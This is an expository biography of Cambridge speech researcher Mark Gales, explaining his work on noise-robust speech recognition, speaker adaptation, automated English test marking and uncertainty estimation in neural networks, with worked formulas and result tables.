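# Mark Gales: from speech recognition to uncertainty in neural models

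## Cambridge, radar work and a doctorate on noisy speech, 1985 to 1997

Mark Gales is Professor of Information Engineering at the University of Cambridge and a Fellow of Emmanuel College. He works on speech and language processing, and first became known for methods that keep a speech recogniser working when the background noise or the speaker changes. More recently, he has also worked on the automatic marking of spoken English tests.

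Gales studied Electrical and Information Sciences at Cambridge from 1985 to 1988. He built his first speech recogniser for his final-year project, working with Steve Young, according to *Speech recognition expert honoured as ISCA Fellow*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of his election as a Fellow of the International Speech Communication Association. He then left speech research for three years. As a consultant at Roke Manor Research, he developed new radar systems for governments and industry, according to Emmanuel College's *Professor Mark Gales*. In 1991 he returned to the Engineering Department as a research associate in its Speech Vision and Robotics group, and in 1995 he completed a doctorate under Young. The title on his thesis is *Model-Based Techniques for Noise Robust Speech Recognition*, but his university and college biographies omit the word "Noise".

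Gales held a research fellowship at Emmanuel from 1995 to 1997. He spent the next two years in the speech group at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York, then returned to Cambridge in 1999 as a lecturer. He became Reader in 2004 and Professor in 2012.

Speech recognition improved considerably during Gales's doctorate. Around 1990, a dictation system needed a head-mounted microphone and a quiet room, and it worked only for the person who had spent time training it. By the middle of the decade, research systems could transcribe unrestricted dictation from new speakers with reasonable accuracy, though a quiet room still helped a great deal.

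### How a recogniser of the 1990s worked

Nearly all of these systems used hidden Markov models (HMMs), which treat speech as a sequence of hidden states, each producing sound measurements with some probability. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2008) is the standard account of the design, though Gales and Young acknowledge that it leans towards Cambridge's version.

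Every 10 milliseconds, the recogniser first turns a window of sound about 25 milliseconds long into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The software measures the energy in about 20 frequency bands, spaced roughly to match human hearing, and takes the logarithm of each energy. These values are in the log-spectral domain. The discrete cosine transform then combines them into a smaller set of numbers, the cepstral coefficients, which carry less overlapping information. Finally, the software adds figures for how fast each coefficient is changing, which brings the vector to about 40 entries.

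Next, the recogniser's acoustic model scores how well the sound fits each possible phone, a basic sound of the language. English has about 40 phones, and "bat" contains three. The model usually represents each phone as three states in a row, for its beginning, middle and end. Every 10 milliseconds the model either stays in its state or moves on, with fixed probabilities. Each state has a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in 40 dimensions) that describes the feature vectors it tends to produce. The mean is the typical vector, and the variance measures the spread. Training sets these numbers automatically from transcribed recordings.

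Using one model for each of about 40 phones is too crude, because a phone sounds different depending on its neighbours. The "oo" in "mood" and the "oo" in "cool" have the same dictionary symbol but sound quite different. Designers therefore build a separate model for each phone in each context and let similar states share parameters, so a large system has between 1,000 and 10,000 distinct states. Larger systems also use a mixture of several Gaussians for each state instead of one.

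The acoustic model cannot settle the words alone. A language model supplies the probability of a word sequence before any sound arrives, typically by counting in large bodies of text how often each word follows the one or two before it. If Y is the sequence of feature vectors and w a candidate sequence of words, the recogniser looks for the w that makes

p(Y | w) × P(w)

as large as possible. The acoustic model gives the first factor and the language model the second. A search program, the decoder, works through the possible word sequences and discards unlikely ones early, since there are far too many to score in full.

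### Why clean training fails in noise

The acoustic model represents each sound only by those means and variances, which describe the recordings used in training. If those recordings came from a quiet office and the user is in a car, the engine adds energy to every band. This can greatly change the logarithm of the energy in bands where the speech is quiet, but hardly affects it where the speech is loud. Because the cosine transform computes each cepstral coefficient from all the bands, even noise confined to a few bands shifts every coefficient. The vectors no longer fall where the Gaussians are, and the right phone may score worse than a wrong one whose mean is nearer the noisy vector.

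That is a mismatch between training and use, which can in principle be repaired. Noise also does damage that cannot be repaired. Gales points out in *Model-Based Approaches to Handling Uncertainty*, a later review of the field, that noise hurts recognition even when training and test conditions match perfectly, because it masks the quieter parts of speech and the differences between words that they carry.

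Engineers had tried several remedies for noise. One was to estimate the clean speech and pass the estimate to an unchanged recogniser. This takes little computation, but in its basic form the recogniser makes no allowance for errors in the estimate, which are large when the noise is loud. Another was to train on noisy speech, which works for the noise in the recordings but requires new recordings, or at least new mixtures, for each new noise. Gales instead changed the model. With a good model of clean speech and a short sample of the noise alone, one should be able to calculate what a model trained in that noise would have looked like.

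### Parallel Model Combination

The calculation is called Parallel Model Combination (PMC). Gales and Young (1993) described it in *HMM recognition in noise using parallel model combination* as a way to approximate the maximum-likelihood model of the corrupted speech, which is the model that makes the noisy data most probable. PMC starts from two HMMs, one for clean speech and one for the noise. For a steady hum, the noise HMM can be a single state with a single Gaussian.

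The speech and noise models cannot be added directly, because sound energies add but the Gaussians describe cepstral coefficients, which are combinations of log energies. PMC therefore reverses the feature extraction. It applies the inverse cosine transform to the means and variances of both models, which returns them to the log-spectral domain, where each number belongs to one frequency band. It then takes exponentials to get energies, adds speech and noise, takes logarithms, and applies the cosine transform to return to cepstral coefficients. The resulting Gaussian for noisy speech replaces the clean one in the recogniser. The decoder, dictionary and language model stay the same.

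In its simplest version, the log-add approximation, PMC does this for the means only and leaves the variances alone. For each frequency band,

noisy mean = log(exp(speech mean) + exp(noise mean)).

If a speech state has a mean of 5 in some band and the noise has a mean of 4, the combined mean is log(exp(5) + exp(4)), or 5.31, which is slightly above the speech mean because the speech is louder. If the noise rises to 6, the combined mean is 6.31, and the speech contributes only the last 0.31. The combined mean always equals the larger of the two values plus a correction, which is at most 0.69 (when they are equal) and shrinks quickly as the difference between them grows.

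To see the effect on recognition, suppose a second speech state has a clean mean of 2 in the same band, 3 units from the first state's mean.

| Noise mean | First state (clean mean 5) | Second state (clean mean 2) | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 5.31 | 4.13 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6.31 | 6.02 | 0.3 |

With the noise at 6, masking leaves the two states with almost the same mean, so this band is nearly useless for telling them apart. PMC places both Gaussians where the noisy vectors will fall, though it does not restore the lost distance between them. The recogniser then stops penalising the right answer for a shift the noise caused, and the band counts for little when it holds little information. Other bands, where the speech is still louder than the noise, can then determine the answer, with the language model's help.

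Means are only half of a Gaussian, and noise changes the spread too. The log-normal version of PMC handles both. If a log energy has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the energy itself has a log-normal distribution, whose mean and variance are

m = exp(μ + σ²/2) and v = m² × (exp(σ²) − 1).

PMC computes m and v for the speech and for the noise. Assuming the two are independent, it adds the means and adds the variances. It then treats the total as if it too were log-normal and inverts the formulas:

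new σ² = log(1 + v/m²) and new μ = log(m) − (new σ²)/2.

If the speech has a mean of 5, the noise has a mean of 4, and each has a variance of 1, the combined mean is 5.46 and the combined variance is 0.71. The mean is higher than log-add's 5.31 because the exponential gives extra weight to the louder values in each distribution. The variance is lower than that of either source because the noise fills the gaps where the speech dips. A recogniser that kept the clean variance of 1 would allow for too much variation in this band. A full system must also apply the same algebra to the covariances between bands, because undoing the cosine transform restores the correlations it had largely removed.

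The rate-of-change figures in the feature vector also have to be adjusted for noise. A common approximation, described in Gales's review, multiplies the speech's rate of change by the speech's share of the total energy in the band, and the noise's rate of change by the noise's share. In the example with speech at 5, the speech's share is 73 per cent when the noise is at 4 and 27 per cent when it is at 6. With the noise at 6, a rise in the speaker's voice therefore registers at about a quarter of the size it would have in a quiet room.

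### Tests, assumptions and cost

Gales and Young (1996), in *Robust continuous speech recognition using parallel model combination*, acknowledged that most of the early experiments on PMC used vocabularies of 10 to 50 words. Small vocabularies are easier to recognise, since a recogniser can lose much of the acoustic detail and still tell ten digits apart. Gales and Young tested PMC on Resource Management, a standard continuous-speech task with a 1,000-word vocabulary.

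Gales and Young (1995) moved to a harder test, dictation, in *The application of parallel model combination to a large vocabulary dictation task*. They tested a state-of-the-art recogniser on the additive-noise part of a 1994 evaluation run by ARPA, the American defence research agency. They compared log-add with a data-driven form of PMC, which draws artificial samples from the speech and noise models, combines them, and measures the mean and variance of the result. They ran the data-driven form twice, once changing the means and variances and once changing only the means. Every variant made the system more robust to the noise, including the crude log-add formula, which matters in practice because log-add requires by far the least computation.

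Besides additive noise, a speech recogniser may have to handle an unfamiliar microphone or telephone line, which boosts some frequencies and weakens others. In the log-spectral domain, this adds a constant to the speech in each frequency band before the noise is mixed in, and PMC can include that constant if it can be estimated. During Gales's Emmanuel fellowship, Woodland, Gales and Pye (1996), in *Improving Environmental Robustness in Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, used PMC in Cambridge's large-vocabulary system with estimates of both kinds of distortion. Their tests included one with several unknown microphones. They also tried an alternative to PMC that fits linear transformations of the model to the new conditions and requires no model of the noise.

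PMC relies on a simplified theory of how speech and noise combine. It adds their energies, which is exact only on average. At any instant the two waves may reinforce or partly cancel each other, depending on their relative phase, and the standard formula leaves that out. One workaround adds speech and noise in another domain, such as amplitude, and tunes the choice on data. Gales says in his review that the physics does not motivate this and that it only adds flexibility. PMC also assumes that noise does not change how long a speaker stays in each state or how the speaker talks, although people do raise their voices in a noisy room. The noise model also has to match the noise actually present, and a sample of engine hum from the start of a journey will not cover a lorry passing ten minutes later.

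In his review, Gales questions most strongly the assumption that noisy speech is Gaussian. Even when clean speech and noise are both Gaussian in the log-spectral domain, their combination is not, and its true distribution over all the features may have many peaks. The usual forms of PMC still fit a single Gaussian to it. Calculating the mean and variance more accurately does not remove this limit, which also applies to Vector Taylor Series compensation, a later and very popular method that Gales places within the PMC framework. Researchers have tried richer distributions, but these require a very large amount of computation.

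Even ordinary PMC required a lot of computation. A large-vocabulary system may hold hundreds of thousands of Gaussians. With 100,000 of them and 40 features, there are 4 million means and 4 million variances to recalculate every time the noise changes. This made it hard for a mid-1990s desktop machine to keep up with a changing environment, and the University of Cambridge names it as the method's main limitation. Cambridge also calls PMC the de facto standard against which researchers compared later noise-compensation schemes. The university is not a neutral judge of its own professor's work, but the profession also recognised the work early, when Gales received a 1997 IEEE Young Author Paper Award for his paper on PMC. To reduce the computation, he later transformed the incoming features and left the model parameters unchanged.

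## Speaker adaptation, the HTK toolkit and uncertain input, 1997 to 2014

In a technical report in May 1997, Gales set out constrained maximum likelihood linear regression (CMLLR), an alternative to recalculating every Gaussian that takes less computation. CMLLR learns a transformation of the feature vectors from a sample of a person's speech, so it can handle new speakers as well as noise. Parallel Model Combination (PMC), by contrast, relies on a formula for how noise combines with speech, and no such formula exists for a new speaker's accent.

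### One matrix for each speaker

CMLLR grew out of maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR), which C. J. Leggetter and Phil Woodland had developed at Cambridge. MLLR moves the means of all the Gaussians with one linear transformation, chosen to make the new speaker's data as probable as possible. In 1996 Gales and Woodland added a second transformation for the variances. CMLLR constrains the means and variances to share a single matrix, so the recogniser can transform the features instead of the model.

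For each feature vector y, the recogniser computes Ay + b, where A is a matrix and b an offset. It then scores the result against the original Gaussian, with mean μ and covariance Σ:

p(y) = |A| × N(Ay + b; μ, Σ).

N is the height of the Gaussian at the transformed vector, and |A| is the size of the determinant of A, the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks volumes. As Gales and Young set out in their review, the score is exactly what the recogniser would get by leaving y alone and changing the Gaussian to

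new mean = A⁻¹(μ − b) and new covariance = A⁻¹Σ(A⁻¹)ᵀ.

This holds because subtracting the new mean from y gives A⁻¹(Ay + b − μ). When this difference is put into the Gaussian formula with the new covariance, the factors of A⁻¹ cancel, which leaves the distance from Ay + b to the old mean, measured with the old covariance. The new covariance also multiplies the constant in front of the formula by |A|.

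Suppose a single feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, A is 0.5 and b is −0.5. A speaker's value of 7 then becomes 3. The original Gaussian has a height of 0.242 at 3, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.121. Changing the model instead gives a Gaussian with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, whose height at 7 is also 0.121.

The determinant matters most when the system estimates A. Without it, a matrix close to zero would map every vector to nearly the same point, b could move that point to the peak of a Gaussian, and any speech would get an excellent score. Gales (1997) therefore ruled out plain linear transformations of the features, apart from an offset, and derived CMLLR as a change to the model. During recognition with a single matrix, |A| multiplies every candidate sentence's score by the same amount, so it does not affect the choice of words.

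With 39 features, the matrix A has 1,521 entries and the offset b has 39, or 1,560 numbers in all. *Broadcast News Transcription Using HTK*, by Woodland, Gales and colleagues, describes the standard Cambridge recogniser of the time, which had 6,399 states with 12 Gaussians each, or nearly 6 million means and variances. (HTK, the Hidden Markov Model Toolkit, is Cambridge's software for building such recognisers.) A change of speaker requires one new matrix and offset, which the recogniser applies once every 10 milliseconds.

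Digalakis, Rtischev and Neumeyer had already published a version of the constraint in *Speaker adaptation using constrained estimation of Gaussian mixtures* (1995), two years before Gales's report. Their transformations were diagonal, so they scaled and shifted each feature separately. Gales extended the method to full matrices, in which every new feature can draw on all the old ones, and to block-diagonal matrices, which mix features only within groups. Mixing features helps model differences between speakers. A longer vocal tract, for example, lowers the resonances of the voice, which moves energy between frequency bands and so changes many cepstral coefficients together. A full matrix can approximate that change, but a diagonal one cannot. Full matrices are harder to estimate, because the determinant ties all the entries together and the system has to improve them step by step.

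The speaker does not have to read a prepared text. The recogniser can transcribe the speech with the unadapted model, estimate A and b as if the transcript were correct, and then transcribe again. Povey and Yao report in *A Basis Representation of Constrained MLLR Transforms for Robust Adaptation* that CMLLR in its original form works poorly with less than about five seconds of speech. They reduced the problem by describing each matrix with a variable number of coefficients. Gales's cluster adaptive training also needs few numbers per speaker. It stores several complete sets of means and represents a new speaker as a weighted sum of them, so only the weights have to be estimated.

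CMLLR is also useful in training. A model trained on hundreds of people uses many of its parameters to describe differences between speakers rather than between words. Speaker adaptive training, a method that others had introduced, gives each training speaker a transformation, re-estimates the Gaussians from the transformed vectors, and repeats the two steps. With CMLLR this is easy to program because each new mean is a weighted average of transformed vectors. The resulting speaker-neutral model needs a transformation before it can recognise anyone's speech, so developers usually keep an ordinary model for the first transcript. According to the University of Cambridge, CMLLR later became a standard transformation in deep-learning frameworks, often under the name feature-space MLLR (fMLLR), and spread to speaker verification and speech synthesis.

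### Semi-tied covariance matrices

Gales applied similar algebra to the correlations that the cosine transform leaves between features. Most recognisers ignored these correlations and stored only 39 variances for each Gaussian, one per feature. A full covariance matrix has 780 distinct values, so the Cambridge recogniser would have needed about 60 million in total. That was far too many to estimate reliably, and using them would have slowed recognition badly.

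With semi-tied covariance matrices, many Gaussians share one matrix A that describes the correlations, and each keeps its own 39 variances. If D is the diagonal matrix of those variances, the full covariance is A⁻¹D(A⁻¹)ᵀ and the score is

|A| × N(Ay; Aμ, D).

Here A transforms the mean as well as the feature vector, so the Gaussian stays in place and only its shape changes. The system can store Aμ in advance and compute Ay once for each vector, which adds almost nothing to recognition time. Training alternates between improving A with the variances fixed and recalculating the variances with A fixed. Gales and Young rank the method among the simplest and most effective of its kind. Cambridge's later broadcast-news systems also used the method's estimation procedure to fit a matrix that reduced 52 features to 39.

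### HTK and the Cambridge evaluation systems

Steve Young began HTK, and Gales was one of many people who later developed it. The Cambridge University Engineering Department published the manual for version 3.4, The HTK Book, in December 2006. It has eleven authors. Gales is listed third, but the names after Young's are in alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate his share of the work. Two of his doctoral students also thank him among the people who built or maintained the toolkit: Liu (2005) in *Discriminative Complexity Control and Linear Projections for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, and Sim (2006) in *Structured Precision Matrix Modelling for Speech Recognition*.

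His part is easier to see in the recognisers that Cambridge built with HTK for competitive evaluations. He is the second author, after Woodland, of the paper on the system for the 1996 broadcast-news evaluation run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. He also co-wrote *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003), on the 2002 telephone system, and he lists a paper on the 2004 broadcast-news system among his publications.

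The 1996 test consisted of four half-hour American television and radio programmes, with studio announcers, interviews, poor lines, background music and non-native speakers. Woodland and colleagues adapted models trained on people reading newspaper text aloud, using about 35 hours of labelled broadcasts. Their system had a word error rate of 27.5 per cent, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. The rate was 18.7 per cent for planned studio speech and 51.0 per cent for a mixed category that included spontaneous speech by non-native speakers.

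Without adaptation, the most detailed acoustic models had an error rate of 30.3 per cent. A single MLLR transformation for each cluster of similar segments reduced this to 27.5 per cent. Woodland and colleagues then gave different groups of Gaussians their own transformations. That approach had worked well on radio recordings from the year before, but this time the error rate rose slightly, to 27.7 per cent. The final system got back to 27.5 per cent only with a language model that favoured words already recognised in the same programme.

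### Uncertainty decoding

CMLLR is less suited to loud noise because the system treats all the transformed features as equally reliable, whether the speech was clear or almost inaudible. Methods that estimate the clean speech have the same weakness.

Uncertainty decoding tells the recogniser how reliable each estimate is. The recogniser widens its variances where noise has made the features unreliable, so those features have less influence on the choice of words. Versions of the idea already existed when Hank Liao, a doctoral student of Gales, developed joint uncertainty decoding. Liao (2007) presented it in *Uncertainty Decoding for Noise Robust Speech Recognition* as a compromise between the speed of transforming features and the accuracy of changing the model.

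The starting point is that the recogniser receives a noisy vector y but has a model of the clean vector x. The score for a state should therefore take in every clean vector that might lie behind the noisy one:

p(y | state) = ∫ p(y | x) p(x | state) dx.

Joint uncertainty decoding divides the recogniser's Gaussians into groups and assumes that, within each group, clean and noisy speech together follow a single Gaussian distribution. The integral then has a simple solution. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ in group r, it is

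|Aᵣ| × N(Aᵣy + bᵣ; μ, Σ + Uᵣ).

Uᵣ is the extra variance due to noise. When Uᵣ is zero, this is the CMLLR formula with a separate matrix for each group. The system calculates Aᵣ, bᵣ and Uᵣ from models of the speech and the noise. The amount of computation depends on the number of groups, whereas in PMC it depends on the number of Gaussians. With more groups, joint uncertainty decoding takes longer and its accuracy approaches that of changing each Gaussian individually.

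The PMC example, a speech state with a mean of 5 in one frequency band, shows how large U can get. If speech and noise each have a variance of 1, and the curve that combines them is approximated by a straight line, U is exp(2 × (noise mean − speech mean)). With a noise mean of 4, the recogniser adds only 0.14 to the speech variance of 1. With a noise mean of 6 it adds 7.4, and with a noise mean of 8 it adds 403, which makes the Gaussian so wide that its score hardly depends on what the microphone picked up in that band.

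Liao and Gales found that this can fail badly at low signal-to-noise ratios, when the noise is loud compared with the speech. The versions that need the least computation select A, b and U from the incoming sound alone and apply them to every Gaussian in the recogniser. When noise dominates, U becomes so large that all the widened Gaussians are practically identical, and the recogniser can no longer tell one word from another.

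It also discards useful evidence. Suppose a moment contains only noise, with a mean of 6. If the system assumes that quiet speech with a mean of 2 lies underneath, it adds about 3,000 to every variance. A quiet sound with a mean of 2 and a loud vowel with a mean of 9 then get almost the same score, because they are 7 units apart and the standard deviation is about 55. But a vowel that loud would have stood out above the noise, so it should score much lower. Liao solved this by tying the extra variance to groups of Gaussians in the acoustic model. The loud vowel's group gets almost no extra variance, so the recogniser can still reject the vowel. For the same number of transformations, this version is as efficient as the one that fails.

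All of this work concerns uncertainty about the input. If a surname were missing from the dictionary, the recogniser would get it wrong even if the recording were clear and U were near zero. Gales later used different methods to study how far to trust a neural network's predictions.

### Doctoral students

Liao and five other students thank Gales as their supervisor in theses dated between 2005 and 2015. Toshiba's European research laboratory helped fund the doctorates of Liao, Rogier van Dalen and Catherine Breslin, and Liao tested his methods on Toshiba's recordings from inside cars.

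Van Dalen (2011), in *Statistical Models for Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, challenged the assumption that noisy speech is Gaussian, which Gales had also questioned. He devised a sampling method whose result approaches the exact score as the number of samples grows. It is too slow for recognition, but he used it as a standard for measuring faster methods and found that a method's distance from that standard predicted its word error rate well. Yongqiang Wang worked on speech in echoing rooms, where earlier sounds overlap later ones. Wang (2015), in *Model-based Approaches to Robust Speech Recognition in Diverse Environments*, also separated the effects of speaker and noise, so that a recogniser could learn a speaker's transformation in one noise and reuse it in another.

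Khe Chai Sim brought semi-tied covariances and several related methods into one framework and trained them to reduce recognition errors directly. Xunying Liu studied how many Gaussians and features a recogniser should have. He found only a weak connection between the word error rate and the probability a model gives to new data, which is the usual basis for choosing a model. His alternative criterion produced more accurate recognisers than the best ones tuned by hand with conventional criteria.

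In *Generation and Combination of Complementary Systems for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Breslin (2008) studied how to train recognisers that make different mistakes, so that combining them removes errors. Adding more recognisers does not always help. On a six-hour broadcast-news test described by Gales and Young, two recognisers with error rates of 13.6 and 13.0 per cent reached 12.8 per cent together, but adding a third raised the rate to 12.9. Breslin therefore concentrated the training of each new recogniser on the errors of the earlier ones. Doing this by changing how the recogniser groups phones by context brought gains on broadcast news in three languages. Changing the training algorithm instead produced recognisers that differed as intended, but the combination method could not exploit the differences.

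### Other languages, synthetic voices and honours

Gales also worked on speech synthesis, aiming for livelier and more expressive voices. The University of Cambridge credits him with efficient ways to separate voice, expression and language so that a developer can control each independently. His work on languages with little data included BABEL and MATERIAL, two projects funded by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The world has about 7,000 languages, according to ISCA's *Prof Mark Gales*, a sheet describing his lectures. Very few of them have the hundreds of hours of transcribed speech that went into Cambridge's English systems.

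Gales received a 2002 Paper Award from the IEEE, the international engineering society, for his paper on semi-tied covariance matrices, according to the Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Mark Gales*. The IEEE made him a Fellow in 2011 "for contributions to acoustic modeling for speech recognition", as quoted in the database entry *Mark J. F. Gales*. The International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) made him a Fellow in 2019 for "wide-ranging, fundamental contributions to research and leadership" in speech recognition, synthesis and statistical modelling algorithms.

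Gales was an associate editor of *IEEE Signal Processing Letters* from 2008 to 2011 and of the IEEE's *Transactions on Audio, Speech and Language Processing* from 2009 to 2013. He later became the *Transactions*' senior area editor for speech recognition and synthesis, and joined the editorial board of *Computer Speech and Language*. He served on the IEEE's technical committee for speech and language processing from 2001 to 2004 and again from 2015 to 2017.

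## Marking spoken English and measuring a network's uncertainty, 2015 to 2021

In the 2010s Gales began to apply speech recognition to language tests. The University of Cambridge launched its Institute for Automated Language Teaching and Assessment (ALTA) in October 2013, with five years of initial funding from the university's exam board, now part of Cambridge University Press & Assessment. Ted Briscoe, a computational linguist, was the director and Gales was principal investigator for speech processing, according to Cambridge Language Sciences' *New Institute for Automated Language Teaching and Assessment (ALTA)*. Candidates accustomed to instant digital services found the wait for results hard to understand, according to Cambridge Assessment's *Keeping Artificial Intelligence Human*, and the board also wanted to give them detailed feedback.

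Gales's group developed technology for auto-markers, systems that predict the score a human examiner would give. The exam board uses it in Linguaskill, a commercial test that hundreds of thousands of candidates have taken, and in Speak & Improve, a free practice site with tens of thousands of users a day. Both figures come from Emmanuel College and date from about 2024.

An auto-marker learns from recordings that examiners have already scored. Candidates differ in first language, accent and ability, and no set of recordings covers every combination. The auto-marker still produces a score for an unfamiliar kind of speaker, but that score may be badly wrong. Linguaskill therefore uses hybrid marking, in which responses that the auto-marker scores with low confidence go to a human examiner, according to Cambridge English's *Building a validity argument for the Speaking test* (2020). This works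 only if the confidence measure identifies the responses that were scored wrongly. For writing tests, examiners also mark a random sample of responses, according to Cambridge English's *A guide to hybrid marking of writing*. This can catch errors that the auto-marker made with high confidence.

### The Gaussian process grader

Earlier systems used a separate filter to remove recordings that a machine could not score. In 2015 van Dalen, Knill and Gales, in *Automatically Grading Learners’ English Using a Gaussian Process*, instead obtained the grade and its uncertainty from the same model. A Gaussian process stores every training candidate and measures how similar a new candidate is to each of them. If x and x′ are the lists of features that describe two candidates' speech, their similarity is

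k(x, x′) = σ² × exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The prediction is a bell curve whose mean serves as the grade and whose variance measures the uncertainty. With only one training candidate, the variance for a new candidate would be

σ² − k(x, x′)² / (σ² + s²),

where s² allows for noise in the examiners' grades. If σ² is 1 and s² is 0.2, the variance is 0.17 for a new candidate with the same features as the training candidate, 0.69 at a distance of ℓ, and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 3ℓ. Once the model's settings are fixed, the variance depends only on how close the new candidate is to the training data, and the grades themselves do not enter the formula.

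Van Dalen and colleagues tested the grader on BULATS, a business English test scored from 0 to 30. The features included pitch, loudness, pauses, hesitations and speaking rate. Some of them relied on a speech recogniser that used Gales's CMLLR and semi-tied transformations but still had a word error rate of 37.6 per cent on learners' speech. They trained the grader on 994 candidates with six first languages and evaluated it on another 226, whom expert examiners had re-marked.

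The automatic grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' grades, close to the ordinary examiners' 0.85. When experts graded the 10 per cent of candidates with the highest variance, the correlation rose to 0.88. Choosing the same number at random would have raised it to only about 0.85. The ordinary examiners also tended to mark the high-variance candidates less accurately, so some of these people were hard to grade.

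None of the features measured what a candidate said. Van Dalen and colleagues acknowledged that people could therefore game a fully automatic version, a problem related to the shortcuts that Gales studied in 2026.

### A neural network with a trained variance

A Gaussian process compares every pair of training candidates, which takes about a million comparisons for 994 people and over 18 million for 4,300. Neural networks handle large datasets more easily, but an ordinary network that predicts a grade gives no measure of its uncertainty. In *Incorporating Uncertainty into Deep Learning for Spoken Language Assessment* (2017), Malinin, Ragni and colleagues looked for a way to add one. Andrey Malinin was then a doctoral student at Cambridge.

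Malinin and colleagues started with a network that has two outputs, a mean and a variance. Ordinary training fits the variance to the spread of grades among similar candidates, but it doesn't make the variance grow for unfamiliar ones, so they added a second stage. They generated artificial candidates from a simple statistical model of the real ones, increasing the spread so that many fell outside the usual range. For each artificial candidate, they trained the network to reproduce the first-stage grade with a larger variance, which rose with the distance from the average real candidate. For real candidates, they trained it to keep its first-stage variance.

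Malinin and colleagues trained on 4,300 BULATS candidates and tested on 224. They compared the network with a Gaussian process and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with different units switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary. Dropout appears twice in the table because they tried it with two activation functions, the formulas that turn a unit's input into its output. The rejection ratio measures how well each method orders candidates for human marking, from 0 for a random order to 1 for a perfect one.

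| Method | Correlation with experts | After experts mark 10 per cent | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.876 | 0.897 | 0.233 |
| Dropout, ReLU units | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.040 |
| Dropout, tanh units | 0.865 | 0.886 | 0.226 |
| Mean and variance, ordinary training | 0.871 | 0.887 | 0.230 |
| Mean and variance, with artificial candidates | 0.871 | 0.902 | 0.364 |

Adding artificial candidates barely changed the accuracy of the grades but clearly improved the choice of which candidates to pass on. At the 10 per cent mark, the lead over the Gaussian process is small and is based on about 22 people. The dropout results also show that an uncertainty measure can be fragile, since changing the activation function moved the ratio from nearly useless to competitive.

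### Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

A single variance cannot show why a grade is uncertain. Data uncertainty arises, for example, when a candidate is on the border between two levels, where even experts disagree, and more training data would not remove it. Knowledge uncertainty arises when, for example, a candidate has an accent that the training data lacked, and developers can use it to choose which recordings to collect next. Gales's earlier work on uncertainty decoding dealt only with noise in the input.

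An ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task, can separate the two. The method uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ p × log₂ p.

It is 0 bits when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction measures total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' own predictions measures data uncertainty. The difference is knowledge uncertainty:

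knowledge uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy.

Suppose two models each choose between two classes. If both give the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), their average is also (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so knowledge uncertainty, the difference, is 0 bits. If one model gives (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1), the average is the same as before, but each model's own entropy is 0, so knowledge uncertainty is 1 bit. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether the models disagree.

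### Prior Networks

Running an ensemble takes several times the computation of a single model. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, proposed a single network that imitates an ensemble. For each input, a Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. The distribution has one positive number, α, for each class. The average probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum makes the distribution sharper. When every α is 1, the distribution is flat, and all sets of class probabilities are equally likely.

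The same entropy formula works here, with the Dirichlet distribution taking the place of the ensemble. For two classes it gives:

| α values | Average prediction | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (99, 1) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.01 bits |
| (50, 50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 bits | 0.99 bits | 0.01 bits |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

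The first row suits a clear, familiar input, the second a familiar but ambiguous one, and the third an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier computes numbers that could serve as α's, but their sum carries no reliable information because training depends only on the average prediction, which is the same for (50, 50) and (1, 1). Malinin and Gales therefore trained the Prior Network to produce a sharp distribution on the correct class for normal training examples and a flat one for a separate set of out-of-distribution examples.

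In one test they trained the network to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and lorries. They used CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different objects, as the out-of-distribution examples. They then mixed in photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen. The detection score is the percentage chance that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so guessing scores 50. The Prior Network scored 98.5 and an ordinary network 90.8.

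The decomposition worked less well on ambiguous images. When Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to handwritten digits and tried to distinguish them from characters of other alphabets, knowledge uncertainty was usually higher for the familiar digits and scored only 22.3. A different measure of the Dirichlet's spread scored 99.8 on the same task.

Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, found a flaw in the training that explains this kind of failure. Suppose people label a blurred image "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half. The training targets are then (101, 1) and (1, 101), two sharp distributions at opposite extremes. The 2018 method minimised the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, in a direction that forces the network to cover both targets. A single Dirichlet can only cover both by spreading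 out, so the network treats an ambiguous image like an unfamiliar one. Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence, and in this reverse direction the targets average to (51, 51), which correctly describes a familiar kind of image that could equally be either class. On CIFAR-10, the change cut the classification error from 14.7 to 7.5 per cent when neither version used an additional training objective. Malinin completed his doctorate in 2019 and moved to the technology company Yandex.

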